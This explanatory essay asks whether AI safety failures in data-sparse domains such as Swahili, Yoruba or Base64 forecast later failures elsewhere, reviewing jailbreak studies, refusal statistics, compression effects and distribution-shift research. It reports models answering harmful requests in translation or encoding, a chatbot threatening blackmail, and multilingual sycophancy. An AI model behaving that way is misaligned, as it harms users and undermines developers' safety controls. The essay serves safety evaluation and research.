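# Do alignment failures in data-sparse domains predict later failures elsewhere?

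## What would it mean for a failure in a data-sparse domain to predict another?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to behave as people intend. Much of it now deals with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of examples. These collections contain a lot of English conversation and code in popular programming languages, but very little Yoruba and few examples of unusual file formats or rare professional tasks. A model can behave well on kinds of input that were common in its training data but badly on those that were rare.

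One hypothesis is that misbehaviour in data-sparse domains is an early sign of misbehaviour that will later appear in data-rich ones, where most people use AI systems. If that were true, developers could monitor a few data-sparse domains and have time to fix a fault before it reached most users. Few studies test the idea directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, considers a related question. It describes an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, and calls it "unclear" whether such incidents foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

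### Why a model can know a domain and still lack safety training in it

Developers first pretrain a language model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and it learns grammar, facts and skills that nobody selected in advance. They then refine it in post-training, using data that takes far more human labour per example, such as sample answers to imitate and ratings of which answers people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline and which conduct to avoid.

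Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas that its safety training doesn't cover. They call this problem mismatched generalization, and add that it could get worse in larger models unless developers extend safety training to match.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) lists the obstacles to getting harmful test prompts in languages other than English. Native speakers willing to write them are expensive and slow to recruit, and machine translation leaves out the local groups, events and slurs that make a request dangerous in a particular place. Developers might ask another language model to write or translate the prompts, but that model often refuses because they are intentionally harmful.

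A data-sparse domain is a kind of input or task with little training data in pretraining, in safety training, or in both. Yoruba is scarce on the web, so it is probably scarce in both. Polish is plentiful on the web, but a developer may have written hardly any safety examples in it. It therefore matters which kind of sparsity a study examines. A dense domain is one that training covers heavily, such as ordinary English chat.

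A learner driver who has spent three hundred hours on dry roads and one hour on ice illustrates two more terms. Icy roads are her data-sparse domain. The first hard frost brings a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions she trained on and those she now meets. If she brakes hard because that has always stopped the car, and skids, she has misgeneralized, which means she has extended a lesson from training to new conditions in a way her instructor did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar failure in an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent could still find its way around, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

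### Misbehaving and misunderstanding

An alignment failure occurs when a model can do what its developers intend but does something else, whereas a capability failure occurs when it cannot interpret the input or do the task.

Suppose someone asks two models, in Swahili, for help with a crime. The first understands the request and gives help it would have refused in English, which is an alignment failure. The second misreads the verb and gives an unrelated answer, which is a capability failure. A test that counts only refusals scores them the same, because neither model refused.

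Refusal rates, the shares of requests that a model declines, therefore need to be compared for harmful and harmless requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports both rates for three small open models. In Swahili, Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9% of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B 38.6% and Gemma-2-9B 86.2%, and all three refused fewer than 10% of harmless requests. In Yoruba, Qwen barely distinguished the two kinds of request, refusing 39.8% of harmless ones and 43.5% of harmful ones, even though it refused a larger share of harmful requests than in Swahili.

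Aziz and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the scarcer languages, well above chance, in many cases where the model went on to answer the harmful ones. A complete lack of information about harm cannot explain those answers, so many of them are better described as alignment failures. However, the result covers only three models of modest size and one kind of misbehaviour.

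If a model answers a harmful request in Swahili because it misread it, the failure predicts little about its behavior in English, which it reads well. But if the model understands the request, internally represents it as harmful and answers anyway, its refusal training has not generalized as far as its understanding. The same gap could plausibly appear in other domains, though whether it does is an empirical question.

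### Three different claims

"Failures in sparse domains predict failures elsewhere" can mean that failures occur together across models, so that models that do badly in Swahili also do badly in English. It can mean that a failure spreads within one model, so that a bad habit learned in one domain changes behaviour in another. Or it can mean that a failure appears in the sparse domain before it appears in the dense one. Only a failure that appears first in the sparse domain can serve as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest and improves forecasts of it.

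To show that failures in two domains occur together, a researcher needs scores from both domains for many models and must check that general ability does not explain the correlation, since a weak model may fail everywhere simply because it is weak. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), capability accounted for 43% of the differences between models in task alignment on one benchmark and 50% on another, while a component unrelated to capability accounted for a further 39% on both. Capability and alignment seem less closely related in *No More, No Less* (2026), which tests whether AI agents use helpful hints in their working files and ignore instructions the user never gave. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent in that test but scored comparatively low on alignment. The correction for capability can therefore be large, and its size varies between tests.

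Models' failure rates in one domain sometimes barely match their rates in another. Neuwinger and colleagues measured how often eight open models complied with harmful requests, first in English and then in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B never complied in English, which tied it for the best score, but it complied 13.7% of the time in translation, the worst score. Llama-3.3-70B was the worst in English at 13.0% and dropped to 5.3% in translation. The translated figure averages over large and small languages, so this is only a rough test of sparse domains. Even a perfect match would not show that failures in one domain come before failures in the other.

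Testing whether a failure spreads from one domain to others requires an experiment. A researcher trains one copy of a model to misbehave in a narrow domain, gives a second copy comparable training without the misbehaviour, and compares the two in domains that the training did not cover. Experiments of roughly this design have produced emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Such a result shows that the narrow training caused the broader misbehaviour, which a correlation alone could not show. It does not show that one failure came before the other, since both may appear at about the same time in training. A failure that researchers introduce deliberately may also spread differently from one that arises by accident.

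What a model learns in one domain may not carry over to others. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined an extra stage of training meant to instil good motives that would carry over to new situations. The motives carried over inconsistently to behaviours that the training had not demonstrated, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override them. Most of the experiments used one fairly simple setting and a single training run per condition. Still, if good conduct generalises this unevenly, bad conduct may not generalise reliably either.

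Showing that failures appear first in the sparse domain requires dated evidence. Researchers would test successive versions of a model in both domains, with equal effort and on the same days, because otherwise the domain with more testers will seem to fail first. They would record a forecast based on the sparse-domain result before they knew the dense-domain outcome. That forecast would have to be more accurate than one based on the dense domain's own record. For example, if a fault already appears in 2% of English conversations and is becoming more common, researchers can predict its rise from the English data without testing in Swahili.

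In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), before any fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset), a language model forecasts the probability that the training will make a target model pick misaligned answers more often. The researchers then score the target on 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. The forecaster's inputs are descriptions of the target model and the failure, along with the same data's effects on other models. The study therefore doesn't test whether failures in data-sparse domains predict failures elsewhere, but the same procedure could be used to test that.

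A failure in a data-sparse domain could predict a later failure elsewhere without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm. This could happen if a common weakness produced both failures and showed up sooner where training data was sparse.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a developer lists 1,000 possible failures before releasing a model, such as inventing a source or deleting a file without permission. Testers find 200 of these in a data-sparse domain, and 20 of those 200 appear elsewhere over the next year. Of the 800 that testers did not find, 40 also appear elsewhere.

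| | Later appears elsewhere | Does not appear elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the sparse domain | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Not seen in the sparse domain | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

If each sighting in the sparse domain counts as a warning, a warning is right 20 times in 200, or 10% of the time. The average failure on the list had a 6% chance of appearing elsewhere. Lift is the ratio of the two, how many times likelier the later failure is after a warning than on average:

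lift = (20 / 200) ÷ (60 / 1,000) = 10% ÷ 6% ≈ 1.7

The hit rate is the share of later failures that came after a warning, here 20 of 60, or 33%. Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure it predicted. The table does not show lead time, which needs to be recorded separately.

Economists have scored warnings of financial crises in this way for decades. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) sorted each month's reading of an economic indicator into the same four cells: a good signal, a false alarm, a missed crisis or a correct silence. The invented figures are plausible by that field's standards. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) found that after a warning from a country's economic output, the chance of a banking crisis was 17.3%, against about 10.1% overall, which is also a lift of about 1.7. After a warning from its strongest indicator,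 an exchange rate far from its trend, the chance of a currency crisis rose from about 27% to 62%.

### Why a real link can still make a poor alarm

In the invented example, the link is statistically significant by ordinary standards. If the 1,000 failures were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about one time in a hundred. But a failure in the sparse domain is still a weak warning, because nine in ten don't go on to appear in other domains. A team that investigated all 200 sparse-domain failures would find 20 that do, while a team that picked 200 of the 1,000 at random would expect to find 12. The eight extra catches may be well worth having if each check takes an afternoon, but much less so if each one delays a release.

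A clean result is even less informative, and treating it as reassurance would be a mistake. When testers find no failure in the sparse domain, the chance of a later failure elsewhere falls only from 6% to 5%, and two thirds of the failures that do appear elsewhere come from this group.

One earthquake can set off others nearby, but it is a weak predictor of a larger one. The US Geological Survey, in *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*, puts the chance that a larger earthquake will follow nearby within a week at about 5%. About half of California's biggest earthquakes had no foreshock, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ*. Seismologists can call a tremor a foreshock only after the larger one has struck. People can judge AI incidents with the same hindsight, because they remember the small failure that came before a big one and forget the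 many small failures that no big one followed.

An indicator can also rank high on lift but low on hit rate. Edison found that the exchange rate ranked first among indicators by its ratio of good signals to false ones, but fifteenth by the share of crises it had flagged at least once. It had signalled for months before some crises and not at all before many others. Her system often missed crises or predicted ones that never came, and she recommended it as a diagnostic aid to supplement ordinary surveillance of each country's economy.

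A forecaster has to set the warning window in advance, as Edison did at 24 months, because without a deadline almost any warning eventually comes true. A failure can also begin before anyone discovers it. If testers find a fault in Swahili in March and in English in May, the apparent lead time is two months, but if both faults were present at release, the true lead time is zero.

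## Why might a failure appear first where training data are thin?

A failure might appear in a data-sparse domain before a data-rich one for at least four reasons. Each reason leads to a different forecast about other domains, so a developer who finds a failure in Swahili needs some idea of which reason applies.

| Explanation | What happens | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden shared cause | The model has a general tendency to misbehave, and dense safety training covers it up | The failure appears wherever that training is missing or wears off |
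| Local gap | The model lacks examples in this one domain | The failure stays there and ends when developers add data |
| Erosion | Compression or further training damages thinly supported behaviour first | The same damage reaches dense domains at a higher dose |
| Growing use | A domain that is rare today becomes common | The failure reaches more people without spreading to other domains |

The Swahili fault would be informative about English only if there were a hidden shared cause or erosion. Growing use exposes more people to the fault but does not spread it beyond Swahili.

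### Missing examples or a hidden tendency?

Mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training, is compatible with both a local gap and a hidden shared cause. Wei and colleagues demonstrated it with Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. They gave GPT-4 32 harmful requests, and it answered 3% of them in plain English and 34% when the exchange was in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% in Base64, but 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not read the encoding, which is a capability failure rather than the alignment failure seen in GPT-4.

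GPT-4 may have lacked examples of refusing in Base64. Or earlier training may have left it disposed to answer almost any request, with safety training suppressing this only on the kinds of input it covered. One way to distinguish these explanations is to add the missing training in one domain and see whether behavior changes in others. Anthropic appears to have trained its Claude v1.3 model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. Yet for each of the 32 requests, some other method worked. The targeted training stopped attacks in one domain, as a local gap predicts, but not in others, as a hidden tendency predicts. The same pattern would appear if developers were suppressing a general tendency one domain at a time.

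GPT-4 already refused nearly all of these requests in plain English when it failed in Base64, so the Base64 failure was not an early sign of an English one. It was a better guide to failures in other sparse domains. GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, but Wei and colleagues suggested that a successor might learn to, which would create another domain that safety training had not covered. They argue that safety mechanisms must therefore become as sophisticated as the models they protect.

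Aziz and colleagues restored refusals in low-resource languages by adding an internal signal taken from high-resource ones, though the scarcer languages needed a stronger signal. This suggests that the model already has a way of refusing that works across languages, but that low-resource languages activate it too weakly. If so, anything that weakened the signal in English could cause the same failure in English. That last step is an inference, but it is the most concrete explanation of how a failure in a data-sparse domain could later appear in a data-rich one.

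*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) measured how readily models agree with a user who is wrong or asks for something harmful. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the sycophancy rate in the least-supported languages was 18.2 percentage points higher than in high-resource languages on neutral topics and 19.8 points higher on safety-critical ones. If these languages lacked only safety examples, the gap should be clearly wider on safety-critical topics, where English has extra protection. The nearly equal gaps suggest a broader weakness, which may include capability failure, since a model that barely reads Khmer could agree by default.

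*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training in English and five other languages. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced usefulness on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones more than it did in English, and it often gave weaker protection too. A hidden tendency to comply would explain the weaker protection but not the lost usefulness on harmless prompts. With little training data, a model may also be less able to tell which requests are harmful.

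### Why skill may carry over to new tasks better than safety

Better training might close these gaps, but Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the difficulty comes from safety itself. Suppose a drone has learned to fly to one spot and must now fly to another a metre further on. The direct route hardly changes, but if a wall now stands in the way, the safe route may be completely different. Similar tasks with similar solutions can therefore have very different safe solutions, which makes the safe ones harder to guess.

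They prove a version of this for a simple system whose state changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + D·w(t)

Here x is the state, u is the controller's action, and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The matrices A, B and D set how strongly each of these affects the next state. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for being in each state, while a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for acting. Each task has a best controller, K_unsafe(Q), that ignores the worst disturbances, and another, K_safe(Q), that guards against them.

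The Lipschitz constant of a controller, written Lip(K), is the most that the controller can change per unit of change in the task. A large constant means that two similar tasks may need very different controllers. Under certain technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ ÷ [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how A, B and R line up. In the simplest case, with one dimension and B = R = α = 1, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (6A). If A is 0.1, the safe controller is at least 1.7 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one, and if A is 0.01, at least 17 times. If A is 0.25, the multiplier is 0.67, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller is more sensitive, although it always was in the paper's simulations.

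They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks in a simulated web browser. In one version GPT-5.2 had safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it had none. On tasks from training, the small model copied GPT-5.2 about equally well in both versions, with an error of 16.5 when GPT-5.2 had the rules and 15.8 when it didn't. On new tasks the error rose to 25.9 with the rules but only to 16.9 without them.

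The gap was wider for a simulated quadcopter. Its error stayed below 1 on familiar destinations with every teacher. On new destinations, the error was about 25 with the unsafe teacher, 145 with one that avoided forbidden areas and 194 with one that coped with disturbances. These errors measure distance from the teacher's actions, so a larger error does not necessarily mean a dangerous action. All the experiments used imitation, and other kinds of training might transfer better.

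The work gives a reason to expect alignment failures on many unfamiliar tasks, but no reason to expect them on familiar ones. In one version of the theory, the controller learns every training task perfectly but still has difficulty with new tasks. A failure on an unfamiliar task would then predict failures on other unfamiliar tasks, and would predict failures in ordinary chat only when users ask for something new.

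### Damage that reaches weak spots first

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes some of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Researchers can vary the amount of either, so erosion is easier to test than the other explanations.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning and counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average.

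| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

About 50 classes would pass the significance threshold by chance alone, so the first result means little. After that, the uneven damage spread from a minority of classes to most of them, while average accuracy fell by only a few points. This is roughly what erosion predicts. But ImageNet's classes have broadly similar numbers of photographs, so rarity cannot explain most of the pattern. When 85 people examined a sample of images, they found that those on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed were often harder to classify. Of these images, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others.

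*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) looked at rarity more directly, using a classifier that labels celebrities as blond or not blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which the classifier wrongly called men blond rose by about half, from a low base of 0.9%, while the same rate for women rose by 6%.

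A rare group can, however, seem little affected by pruning simply because the model was already doing badly on it. In their figures, the classifier failed to identify 63% of blond men as blond before pruning, and that rate rose by 8%. It missed 19% of blond women, and that rate rose by 40%. Total error rose by about a quarter for both men and women.

Compression also has mixed effects on rare languages. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compared the damage to a 103-billion-parameter model in nine languages with the amount of web text in each. The amount of text accounted for 24% of the variation in damage at 8 bits and 63% at 4 bits, so the link was stronger under heavier compression. On difficult prompts, however, human judges rated a gentler 4-bit version 16.6% worse than the original in French and 16.0% worse in Japanese, but only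 4.6% worse in Korean, which had the least web text of the nine. Automatic tests had measured a loss of only 0.3% in French.

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) found that 4-bit compression lowered scores on a reasoning test more in Swahili than in English for all four small models tested. In the larger Gemma model, the score fell 7.1 points in Swahili and 4.3 in English. However, the largest losses were in Russian, at 16.1 points in one Qwen model, and Arabic, at 11.4 in the larger Gemma. In the smaller Gemma, the Yoruba score rose by a point, which was within the noise. It had started at 13.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. A domain where a model already fails almost completely cannot give early warning of further damage.

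Some of the damage also depends on how developers compress a model. Many methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that multilingual samples can preserve performance better than English ones. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate harm to other languages in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, even with English samples. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, compressed small models to 3 bits and measured two to four times as much damage to text prediction in other languages as in English. Some of this damage can be repaired one language at a time. Small corrections recovered 70–83% of the loss in text prediction in languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17–28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test.

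All these language results concern capability. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, measured how often three models responded safely to harmful prompts. Under both of the 4-bit methods they tried, the share of safe responses fell further in Korean and Arabic than in English in every model. Both languages have plenty of web text, so any sparsity here is more likely to be in safety training. The results for Llama-3.1-8B come closest to what erosion predicts:

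| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Safe in English | Safe in Korean | Safe in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| 8-bit (LLM.int8) | 83.1% | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |

Quantizing one model to 8 bits hardly changed its share of safe answers in English but lowered it in Korean and Arabic. At 4 bits, the share fell in English too. But this pattern depends on the quantization method and the model. With a different 8-bit method, the share fell slightly more in English than in Korean, and in the other two models it hardly changed in English even at 4 bits. Nonsensical answers also lower the share of safe ones, so some of the decline may be a failure of capability rather than alignment. This is especially likely with GPTQ, which cut Llama's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice safety test from 76.5%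 to 34.7%.

In a further experiment, Al Hakim and colleagues used mainly English data to find the weights that mattered most for safety and fairness, kept those at full precision, and compressed the rest to 4 bits. The share of Llama's responses that were safe rose to 66.1% in Korean and 89.1% in Arabic. This suggests that safe behaviour in the three languages depends on some of the same weights, so failures in those languages could have a shared cause. However, protecting these weights cannot by itself explain why the compressed model became safer than the original, so something else must also have changed.

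Further training can weaken a model's safety even when the new data are harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 innocuous examples in one of nine languages, then tested them on 440 harmful prompts. In two thirds of cases, compliance with the harmful prompts rose proportionally more in the training language than it did when models were trained and tested in English. This is partly because models usually complied less often in other languages before this training, so the same increase was proportionally larger.

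In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, the damage was not consistently worse in languages with less training data. English training barely changed Gemma-3-4B, but after training in Portuguese, which is not short of data, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts. In the smaller Gemma model, Irish was the only training language that did not sharply raise compliance, although it is probably among the scarcest of the nine. Compliance in the smallest Qwen model mostly fell, perhaps because the training had damaged the model more generally. These results show that English tests can miss harm in other languages, but not that the harm reaches English later.

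### When a rare domain becomes common

A failure can also become more widespread without any change to the model, if use shifts toward the sparse domain. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of conversations in a sparse domain and 0.1% of all others. If the sparse domain accounts for 1% of use, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If that share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 1.1%, even though the rate within each domain has not changed.

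This may already be happening with some languages. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, describes AI systems used at scale for health, legal and governance work in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries without safety tests in the languages they serve. It also cites earlier work in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Similarly, Slutzky and colleagues note that people now choose an AI agent's tasks after its release, so tasks missing from training become part of everyday use.

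To forecast this kind of failure, a developer needs to know how often the model fails in the domain and how fast use of the domain is growing. Growing use also brings more examples and complaints, which may lead developers to fix the fault before most of the new users arrive.

### Why sparse domains may lag instead

There is a good argument that a model's behavior in sparse domains is better evidence of how it used to behave than of how it will behave. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that neural networks learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with the ones they use most often. ("Quantization" here refers to these chunks, not to compressing weights.) The theory explains how average performance can improve smoothly even though individual skills appear suddenly. The paper confirms the theory's predictions on toy datasets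 and finds tentative support in language models.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives the rule as t ∝ 1/p, where t is the time needed to learn a skill and p is how often the skill comes up. Suppose a request that a model should refuse comes up in English once in every 1,000 training examples and in Swahili once in every 100,000. If the model learns to refuse in English after 10,000 steps, it will need a million in Swahili. A developer who stops at 100,000 steps will have a model that refuses in English but still complies in Swahili. The Swahili failure is left over from earlier in training, when the model failed in both languages.

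The same reasoning applies to bad habits that a model learns in training. If human raters reward flattery, and most of their ratings are of English conversations, the model should start flattering people in English before it does so in Swahili.

The rule is only approximate. *Physics of Skill Learning* notes that the original model usually underestimates how quickly performance improves during training. Frequency is a stand-in for usefulness, according to the summary in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), so a model could learn a rare skill early if that skill greatly reduces its errors. The Swahili example assumes that a model learns each language separately, but results from Aziz and colleagues suggest that models use some of the same mechanisms to refuse in different languages. The theory describes how models acquire skills, so it does not predict which skills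 a model loses first when developers compress or retrain it.

Testing older versions of a model could help distinguish a leftover from a warning. If earlier versions misbehaved in both English and Swahili, and the current one misbehaves only in Swahili, the Swahili failure is probably a leftover. If earlier versions behaved well in both, and behavior in Swahili got worse after an update or compression, erosion is more likely, and it would make sense to test English after further updates of the same kind or stronger compression.

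## What does research on distribution shift say about predicting one domain from another?

Comparing successive versions of a model in English and Swahili is most useful if results in the two languages are related in some regular way. Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar question for years, mostly with image classifiers. They test whether a model's accuracy on data like its training data predicts its accuracy after a distribution shift. Almost all of this research measures accuracy, which reflects capability, so it applies to alignment failures only by analogy.

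### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from old statistical methods to modern neural networks. It measured each model's accuracy on familiar data (new examples from the same source as its training data) and on shifted data (examples from a different source). In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that familiar accuracy accounts for.

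| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from automatic cameras | Photos from cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |

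Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Making a model bigger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind kept it on the same line relating scores on the original and shifted data. The satellite test comes closest to a sparse domain because it scores each model on the region of the world where it does worst, though that region may not be the one with the least training data.

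The models fall close to a straight line only after a change of scale:

probit(shifted accuracy) = a × probit(familiar accuracy) + b

The probit turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 98%. This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 95% to 99% is about seven times as large a change as going from 50% to 54%. The slope, a, is the change in shifted performance per unit of change in familiar performance. A negative b lowers shifted performance for every model.

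Miller and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case. The two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and moves their centres slightly in a random direction. The line then has a slope of α ÷ γ and an offset of zero, and departures from it shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

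The proof assumes that the direction of the nudge is independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the line can disappear. People who write jailbreaks look for inputs that defeat a particular model, so the failures they find in an odd encoding are less likely to follow a line than failures ordinary Yoruba speakers run into.

### What a line would mean for refusals

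Suppose refusals of harmful requests followed such a line, with invented values a = 1 and b = −0.8, and all the models refused harmless requests at the same low rate.

| Refusal rate in the dense domain | Its probit | After subtracting 0.8 | Refusal rate in the sparse domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.48 | 68% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.84 | 80% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.53 | 94% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 2.29 | 99% |

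Small differences between models in the dense domain become larger in the sparse one. For example, two models that refuse 95% and 99% of harmful requests in the dense domain are almost 14 percentage points apart in the sparse one, so testers need fewer prompts to tell them apart. But the ratio between their failure rates falls from five in the dense domain to about three in the sparse one.

Some real safety data also show magnification, though this evidence comes from only one model. Al Hakim and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B with two 4-bit methods. Under both, the model's share of safe responses, measured on the probit scale, fell about 2.7 times as much in Korean as in English, consistent with a line of slope 2.7.

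A line of this kind relates accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data at the same moment, and does not forecast later accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested some of their networks after every pass through the training data and found that the networks stayed on the same line throughout. The two accuracies improved together, so a change in one was not an early sign of a change in the other.

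If results in the two domains fall on a perfect line, the sparse domain can make a decline detectable with fewer prompts, but it adds no information about the future that the English results lack. Suppose three successive versions of a model refuse 99.9%, 99% and 95% of harmful requests in English, and therefore 99%, 94% and 80% in the sparse domain. A team that investigates whenever a refusal rate falls below 96% would act on the second version if it watched the sparse domain, but only on the third if it watched English, even though the model got worse in both domains at once. The team could have had the same warning from English by setting its threshold there at 99.5% and running enough prompts to measure the rate precisely.

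### Where the line breaks

The linear fit in the table is weakest for the wildlife photos, and that row covers only models pretrained on ImageNet. Among 63 models trained only on the wildlife photos, R² was 0.536. Miller and colleagues found almost no linear relationship when models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on samples from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

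Random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photos also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photos, R² rose to 0.93. A sparse domain that looks only mildly different to a person may therefore still not fit the line.

One common reason models fail in a new domain is that they rely on a spurious feature, a clue that works in the training data but not elsewhere. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, give the standard example of photos in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier can learn to rely on the background and then fail on a cow in a desert. They show that this can happen even when the animal's shape is enough to identify it. By analogy, a chatbot might refuse harmful requests because it recognises certain English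 words rather than the harm itself. It would pass tests in English but fail when a user translated or encoded the request.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, using more than 400 satellite-image models, that mistakes in the training data can turn the correlation negative. In their training images, the region was a spurious clue to the correct label, and they corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among models that memorised all the labels, those with higher familiar accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, even though the spurious clue remained, and weaker but still positive when models trained on the corrupted labels without fully memorising them.

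A wrong label contradicts the features that matter, so a model can memorise it only by using irrelevant details, called nuisance features. Relying on these details does little harm on familiar data, but it can lead the model to wrong answers when a shift changes them. In a simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data, because the larger datasets contained more wrong labels to memorise.

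Sanyal and colleagues also prove a result for a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Under certain conditions, an example that the classifier puts in the positive class will flip to the other class after the shift with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k × (τγ − C/k)² ÷ (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. γ is the average push of the shift against those weights, σ is the random spread of the shift, and C is the largest margin by which the classifier decides any example. If all the weights are 1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 5, then at least 46% of these examples flip with 20 nuisance features, and at least 94% flip with 40.

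The human ratings that developers use in post-training also contain mistakes. If a chatbot memorised those mistakes, its behavior in a sparse domain might get worse as its English scores improved, and a developer who assumed a positive correlation would wrongly expect both to improve together. This is an analogy, since the evidence comes from image classifiers and simulations.

Averages can hide reversals of this kind. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers models that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. Across models, accuracy on familiar hospital systems had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on a new one, but the researchers found a subset containing 77% of the new images in which the correlation was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions around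 the lungs and heart.

They repeated the search with 710 language models that sorted online comments into toxic and non-toxic. In a subset containing about half of the shifted comments, the correlation was −0.3 or lower. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest such subset contained only 6% of the images.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets with negative correlations, and searching enough subsets will turn up some by chance. But they checked each subset on models not used in the search, and randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. A safety score averaged over fifty languages could likewise rise with the English score while the scores in some of those languages fell.

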